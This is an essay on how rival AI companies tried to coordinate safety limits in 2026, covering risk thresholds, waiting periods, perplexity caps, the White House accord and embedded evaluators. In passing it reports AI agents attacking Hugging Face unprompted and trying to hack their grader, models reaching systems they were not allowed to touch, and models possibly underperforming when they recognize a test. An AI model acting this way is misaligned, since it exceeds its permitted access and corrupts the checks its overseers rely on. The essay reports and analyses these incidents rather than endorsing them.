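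Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models had not already mastered, that independent groups had validated, and that covered the whole task. They found none that met all three requirements. Models do very well on some written tests, but knowing the answers may not help a person overcome the practical obstacles.

Trials in which people work with a model are more realistic, but only Anthropic had run the kind considered most relevant, and outsiders couldn't repeat them. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

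In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower biological threshold. The line between experts and amateurs is therefore hard to locate when testing a model, even though it stands out on paper. Two developers could adopt the same written threshold in good faith, test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions.

Anterola and colleagues say that setting a floor would require experts to estimate how much AI helps with the obstacles that currently stop most attackers, and to state how uncertain they are. The floor could then apply once attackers' estimated chance of success had risen by an agreed factor, such as two.

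### When a precise line misses the danger

A threshold is precise if everyone who checks it gets the same answer, and valid if crossing it means the danger has grown. Developers need both, but often have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

Embryo research shows how a precise threshold can stop working. Scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. Matthews and colleagues explain that such a structure could take less than 14 days to imitate a stage that real embryos reach around day 17, without ever forming a primitive streak. Neither the 14-day limit nor the streak would then show how far it had developed. An AI risk threshold could fail in the same way if a new kind of system became dangerous through an ability that the test didn't cover.

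The formula for expected harm has the opposite weakness. It measures something people care about, but Anterola and colleagues say that most of the inputs are their own guesses. They estimated one important success rate in two ways and got 60% and 8.4%. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders, which could offset part of the harm.

These guesses matter for coordination because each company could choose guesses that suit it. In the example with invented numbers, a company that thinks restricted access scales the harm by 0.3 expects its model to add $3 million in harm. A rival that uses 0.6 expects $6 million. With a limit of $5 million, the first company releases its model and the second does not, although their models are equally capable and they follow the same rule. To prevent this, an outside body would have to set the inputs for everyone. It would be more practical to use the formula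 as Anterola and colleagues intend, to help decide in advance where a capability threshold should be, and then rely on a test to show when a model has reached it.

A test may also understate a model's abilities, because a model that recognizes the test might do worse than it would in real use. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the weaker result from Opus 4.6. Failing a test therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, although passing proves that it has the ability. This means developers can rely more on a result above the threshold, which calls for added safeguards, than on a result below it, which suggests that none are needed.

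A benchmark also becomes less useful once models solve nearly all its problems, because scores can then hardly rise even if progress accelerates dramatically. Anterola and colleagues preferred the Epoch index to METR's time horizon partly because the index's managers can keep adding harder benchmarks. But the choice of benchmarks could affect whether a company appears to have crossed the floor, so rivals would need to agree on who makes that choice before any of them gets close.

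Companies might also treat a common floor as the most they need to do, much as many credit card issuers came to charge the legal maximum rate. Anterola and colleagues would let companies set stricter thresholds, but competition discourages them from doing so. The danger seems greatest for automated research, where the proposed floor follows the more permissive of two existing thresholds. Anthropic could raise its limit from twofold to fivefold and say that it still met the industry standard.

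The case for a floor is stronger where companies have no threshold to weaken, as with Anthropic on cyberattacks. Even a lenient floor would give their rivals a definite minimum to expect from them. Companies that already have stricter rules could adopt the floor and promise not to loosen those rules for a fixed period.

Enforcement would remain a problem. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework but not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard. Until some authority can enforce the shared standard, a developer that meets it will have to trust its rivals to do the same.

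## The 2026 call to pace the frontier as a test

Rival AI companies had an unusual chance to build that trust in the autumn of 2026, when several of their leaders backed a proposal to "pace the frontier" within a single day. This means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, without stopping development. If a widely known account of AI's future can coordinate competitors, there should be some sign of it in the months that followed.

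### A phrase spreads in nine hours

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,386 at a later one. The signatories asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down, which is easier to agree on than actually slowing down. They did not propose a speed or say what event should trigger the tools' use. John Schulman valued the statement for creating common knowledge and wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

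The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed the call. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that in September Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. A rival would have been wrong to treat the scientist's signature as Meta's position.

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times, all Eastern:

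- 10 a.m.: Amodei's essay appears.
- 11 a.m.: Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, writes "Dario is right."
- 12:30 p.m.: OpenAI's Sam Altman writes that he agrees "we need to pace the frontier".
- 7 p.m.: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the direction correct and adds that the details need working through.

These endorsements made it close to common knowledge among the companies that their leaders wanted to slow down, but not by how much. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A company could meet that description by moving 1% slower, and its rivals could not know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

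### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure.

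His essay gave rivals a shared scenario and, unlike a bare forecast, a plan to go with it:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
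3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. That is a reasonable first step in an assurance game, because evaluators burden a company much less than a long delay and can later tell its rivals whether it is keeping more demanding promises. But Amodei's summary of the plan did not include an event that should prompt companies to slow down.

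He did explain what a slowdown would be for. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He believes an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause would benefit the companies more now than it would have then, which makes it more likely that they are in an assurance game.

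### A document everyone could sign

On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack systems in unintended ways.
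- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

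The condition that worked best in the minimum-effort experiments was the one in which the experimenter read the same advice aloud to everyone. The signing came close to this, because executives of competing companies watched one another accept the same page of text. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which helps explain how Meta could sign two weeks after Zuckerberg had pushed back against a slowdown. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that he described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to".

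The signatories and their audience also disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". A company could therefore know that all its rivals had signed without knowing whether they planned to go further.

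### Two limits on one day

The companies made more specific but different proposals on November 30. Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their proposal for limits on superintelligence.

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company that finishes a new frontier model has to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

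The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast the cycle of self-improvement would be without it. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if it couldn't start work on a new model until the last one was available to help.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
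| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait hardly matters while models take months to build. But even if AI could build its successor instantly, a company could produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. The wait automatically constrains companies more as self-improvement speeds up, so rivals don't have to agree on when self-improvement has begun.

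They would still have to agree on what counts as a new frontier model. A company could call a large improvement a minor update, or put more progress into each generation. It could also keep working with its older models during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests. Because outsiders can't see when a company starts using a model internally, checking compliance with the limit requires evaluators inside the company.

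OpenAI's proposal limits capability instead of speed. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had enough safeguards. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, Constantin reports. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Roughly, a model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

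According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. It does this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in measurement could matter a lot.

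Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because he thinks companies can game benchmarks and interpret them in different ways (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race*, 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that companies can game perplexity too, and he raised two other problems.

One problem is that each company tests on its own code. Suppose two companies have identical models, but one company's code is easier to predict, so its model has a loss of 0.80 while the other's has a loss of 0.90. A rule against going below 0.85 would stop the first company and let the second continue. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same secret text.

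The other problem would remain even with a common test, because loss does not capture gains from later training. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, both have a loss of about 0.904, but later training gave o1 a score of 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding outputs that score well, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

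Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once. Using several would probably describe AI progress better, but it would make a worse focal point unless the companies also agreed on how to combine them. Without that agreement, each company could cite a measure on which it was still below the limit.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What should companies limit? | How soon a new model can help build the next | How capable models become relative to people |
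| How should they measure progress? | Several measures at once | Perplexity |
| When may a company go further? | After a fixed wait | After showing that it has enough safeguards |
| Where is the limit? | 60 to 90 days by law, 14 for Anthropic now | Not stated |
| Who checks? | Evaluators inside the companies | Not stated |

Companies could adopt both proposals, but the two would burden them differently. A limit on capability burdens whichever company is closest to it and lets the others catch up, while a waiting period burdens every company whose models help to build their successors. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the employees' statement in July but disagreed four months later about what to measure in a slowdown.

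They did agree to disclose more. OpenAI published its perplexity scores on November 22, and Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days later. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's scores as a step towards a common measure. These exchanges resemble the early moves of the gasoline retailers in Perth, who also had to learn how their rivals would respond.

### What changed inside the companies

The companies acted most consistently on outside evaluators. Altman called the idea "great" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Six days after the September essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team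 from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement that included METR.

That makes METR a little like the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed, because it can look inside two competitors and publish what it finds. But their auditor would have the power to enforce a pause, which METR lacks. Anthropic can also require METR to leave some sensitive findings out of its reports, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

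The sharpest criticism comes from Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

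Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators within AI companies. Tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, and outsiders can study those only from inside the company. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it would benefit if the practice spread. The paper shows why access is necessary, but it doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority. For coordination, evaluators need to be independent enough that rivals believe them, even if they can't order anyone to stop.

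The evidence on whether developers actually slowed down is mixed. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it interrupted work on its strongest models in September. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. These delays probably hurt both companies somewhat.

However, on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented products that make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Anthropic published the documentation for a new model on November 9, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gives no sign that the essay had slowed the company's research by then.

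Anthropic's waiting period may be the clearest sign of how much competition still mattered. The 14 days it adopted alone are between a sixth and a quarter of what it wants the law to require of everyone. A company in an assurance game might accept a short wait alone and a longer one if its rivals did too. But a company that wanted credit for caution without waiting long might do the same.

### A focal point, a shock or an election

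The companies may have moved together for reasons that have little to do with a focal point. One is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed incidents in which models reached systems they weren't supposed to touch, and OpenAI's pause followed an accident of its own. These incidents explain why the companies became more worried, but not why Musk, Altman and Hassabis all spoke within nine hours of Amodei, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's essay explains the timing better, although an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire warning about AI, which may have prepared the others to speak.

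Some of the movement came before the essay. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared ways to decide when development should slow or stop. In an interview recorded on the Friday, the day before Amodei published, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public that year. The essay therefore can't have caused OpenAI's concern, though it may have given the company a phrase for that concern and an occasion to express it.

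Politics could also explain the timing. The midterm elections were less than two months away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. But the companies' most specific proposals came at the end of November, along with Anthropic's delays. If the companies had only wanted to get past the elections on November 3, they should have lost interest by then.

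That isn't a clean test, because the pressure continued after the vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company worried about new laws had as much reason to appear careful in late November as in September.

The companies had commercial reasons too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. After a series of accidents, customers and investors may prefer companies that seem responsible. On the morning Anthropic announced its waiting period, its shares rose about 8%. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that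 investors expected the plan to be very expensive.

These explanations are compatible with a focal point. Accidents and the threat of regulation can lower the payoff from racing, turning a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A public essay can then show each company that its rivals have noticed this too. A focal point best explains the speed of the endorsements, the shared phrase, and perhaps the choice of embedded evaluators over some other form of oversight.

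It explains much less about pacing itself. If Amodei's proposal had become a focal point for how to slow down, OpenAI would have had a reason to adopt his waiting period even if it preferred a different rule. Instead, the two companies published different rules on the same day. Amodei had proposed evaluators in September, so the companies had less time to settle on a rule than on evaluators, and a common limit could still emerge.

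### Objections and replies

Sacks responded to the September endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for newcomers.

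Altman replied in part that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The companies' later delays also partly meet Sacks's dare. But his test can't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones, because a developer in an assurance game may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

The kind of law a company asks for is a better test of regulatory capture. Passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company mainly trying to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite. His proposals could still favor large companies, since smaller ones may not be able to afford audits and resident evaluators.

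Others object that Chinese developers won't wait. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the delay exceeded the American lead.

The size of that limit depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and Chinese companies keep progressing at the pace the Americans would have kept without a rule. If models take 120 days to build, a 14-day wait slows the Americans by about 10%, and their lead lasts almost five years. A 90-day wait slows them by 43%, and the lead lasts 14 months. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, a 90-day wait eliminates the lead in eight months. So the rule would do the most for safety when AI speeds up building, but that is also when the Americans would lose their lead fastest, unless China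 adopted the rule too.

In response, Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could preserve the lead for longer. He would also seek agreements with China, starting with the easiest, a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

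Another objection is that companies shouldn't make these decisions at all. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) argues that the White House accord turned self-regulation into state policy, because no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. The companies partly agree. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Yet the companies are writing the proposals society would choose from. A focal point that forms among them before a public debate could be hard to change later, even if the public preferred a different one.

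Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation Amodei wants but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Anthropic's strategy undermines itself, because trying to lead the race to superintelligence to set an example on safety encourages rivals to race as well as to copy its precautions. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that a leading company can do more to move its competitors towards better practices. He concedes that a company in second place can do some of this too.
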